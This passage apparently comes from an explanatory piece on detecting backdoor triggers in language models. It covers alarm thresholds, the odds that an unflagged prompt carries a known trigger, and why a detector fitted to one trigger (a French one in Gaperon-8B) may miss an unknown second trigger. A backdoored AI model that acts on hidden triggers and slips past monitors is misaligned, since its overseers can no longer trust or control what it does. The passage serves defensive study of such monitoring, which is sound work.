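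How the company responds to an alarm also affects how many false alarms it can tolerate. At the laboratory detector's false alarm rate of 1%, switching to another model would give 100,000 people a day a somewhat weaker answer, which may be acceptable, but blocking their accounts would not be. A company might reasonably use a low threshold for the mild response and a much higher one for anything drastic.

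When the monitor does not flag a prompt, the company has evidence only about the known trigger. A random prompt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of containing that trigger. If it is not flagged, the chance falls to about 1 in 9.9 million, as long as the monitor's 99% recall still holds on live traffic. This is good evidence that the known circuit is inactive on that prompt.

The claim that the model has no hidden trigger is much broader, and the absence of an alarm may not support it at all. If a second trigger has no effect on the detector, the detector flags prompts containing it 1% of the time, like any others, so they are as common among unflagged prompts as among all prompts. A detector fitted to the French trigger in Gaperon-8B might also catch the German one, since some features respond to both. But the company could confirm this only if it already knew the German trigger and tested it.
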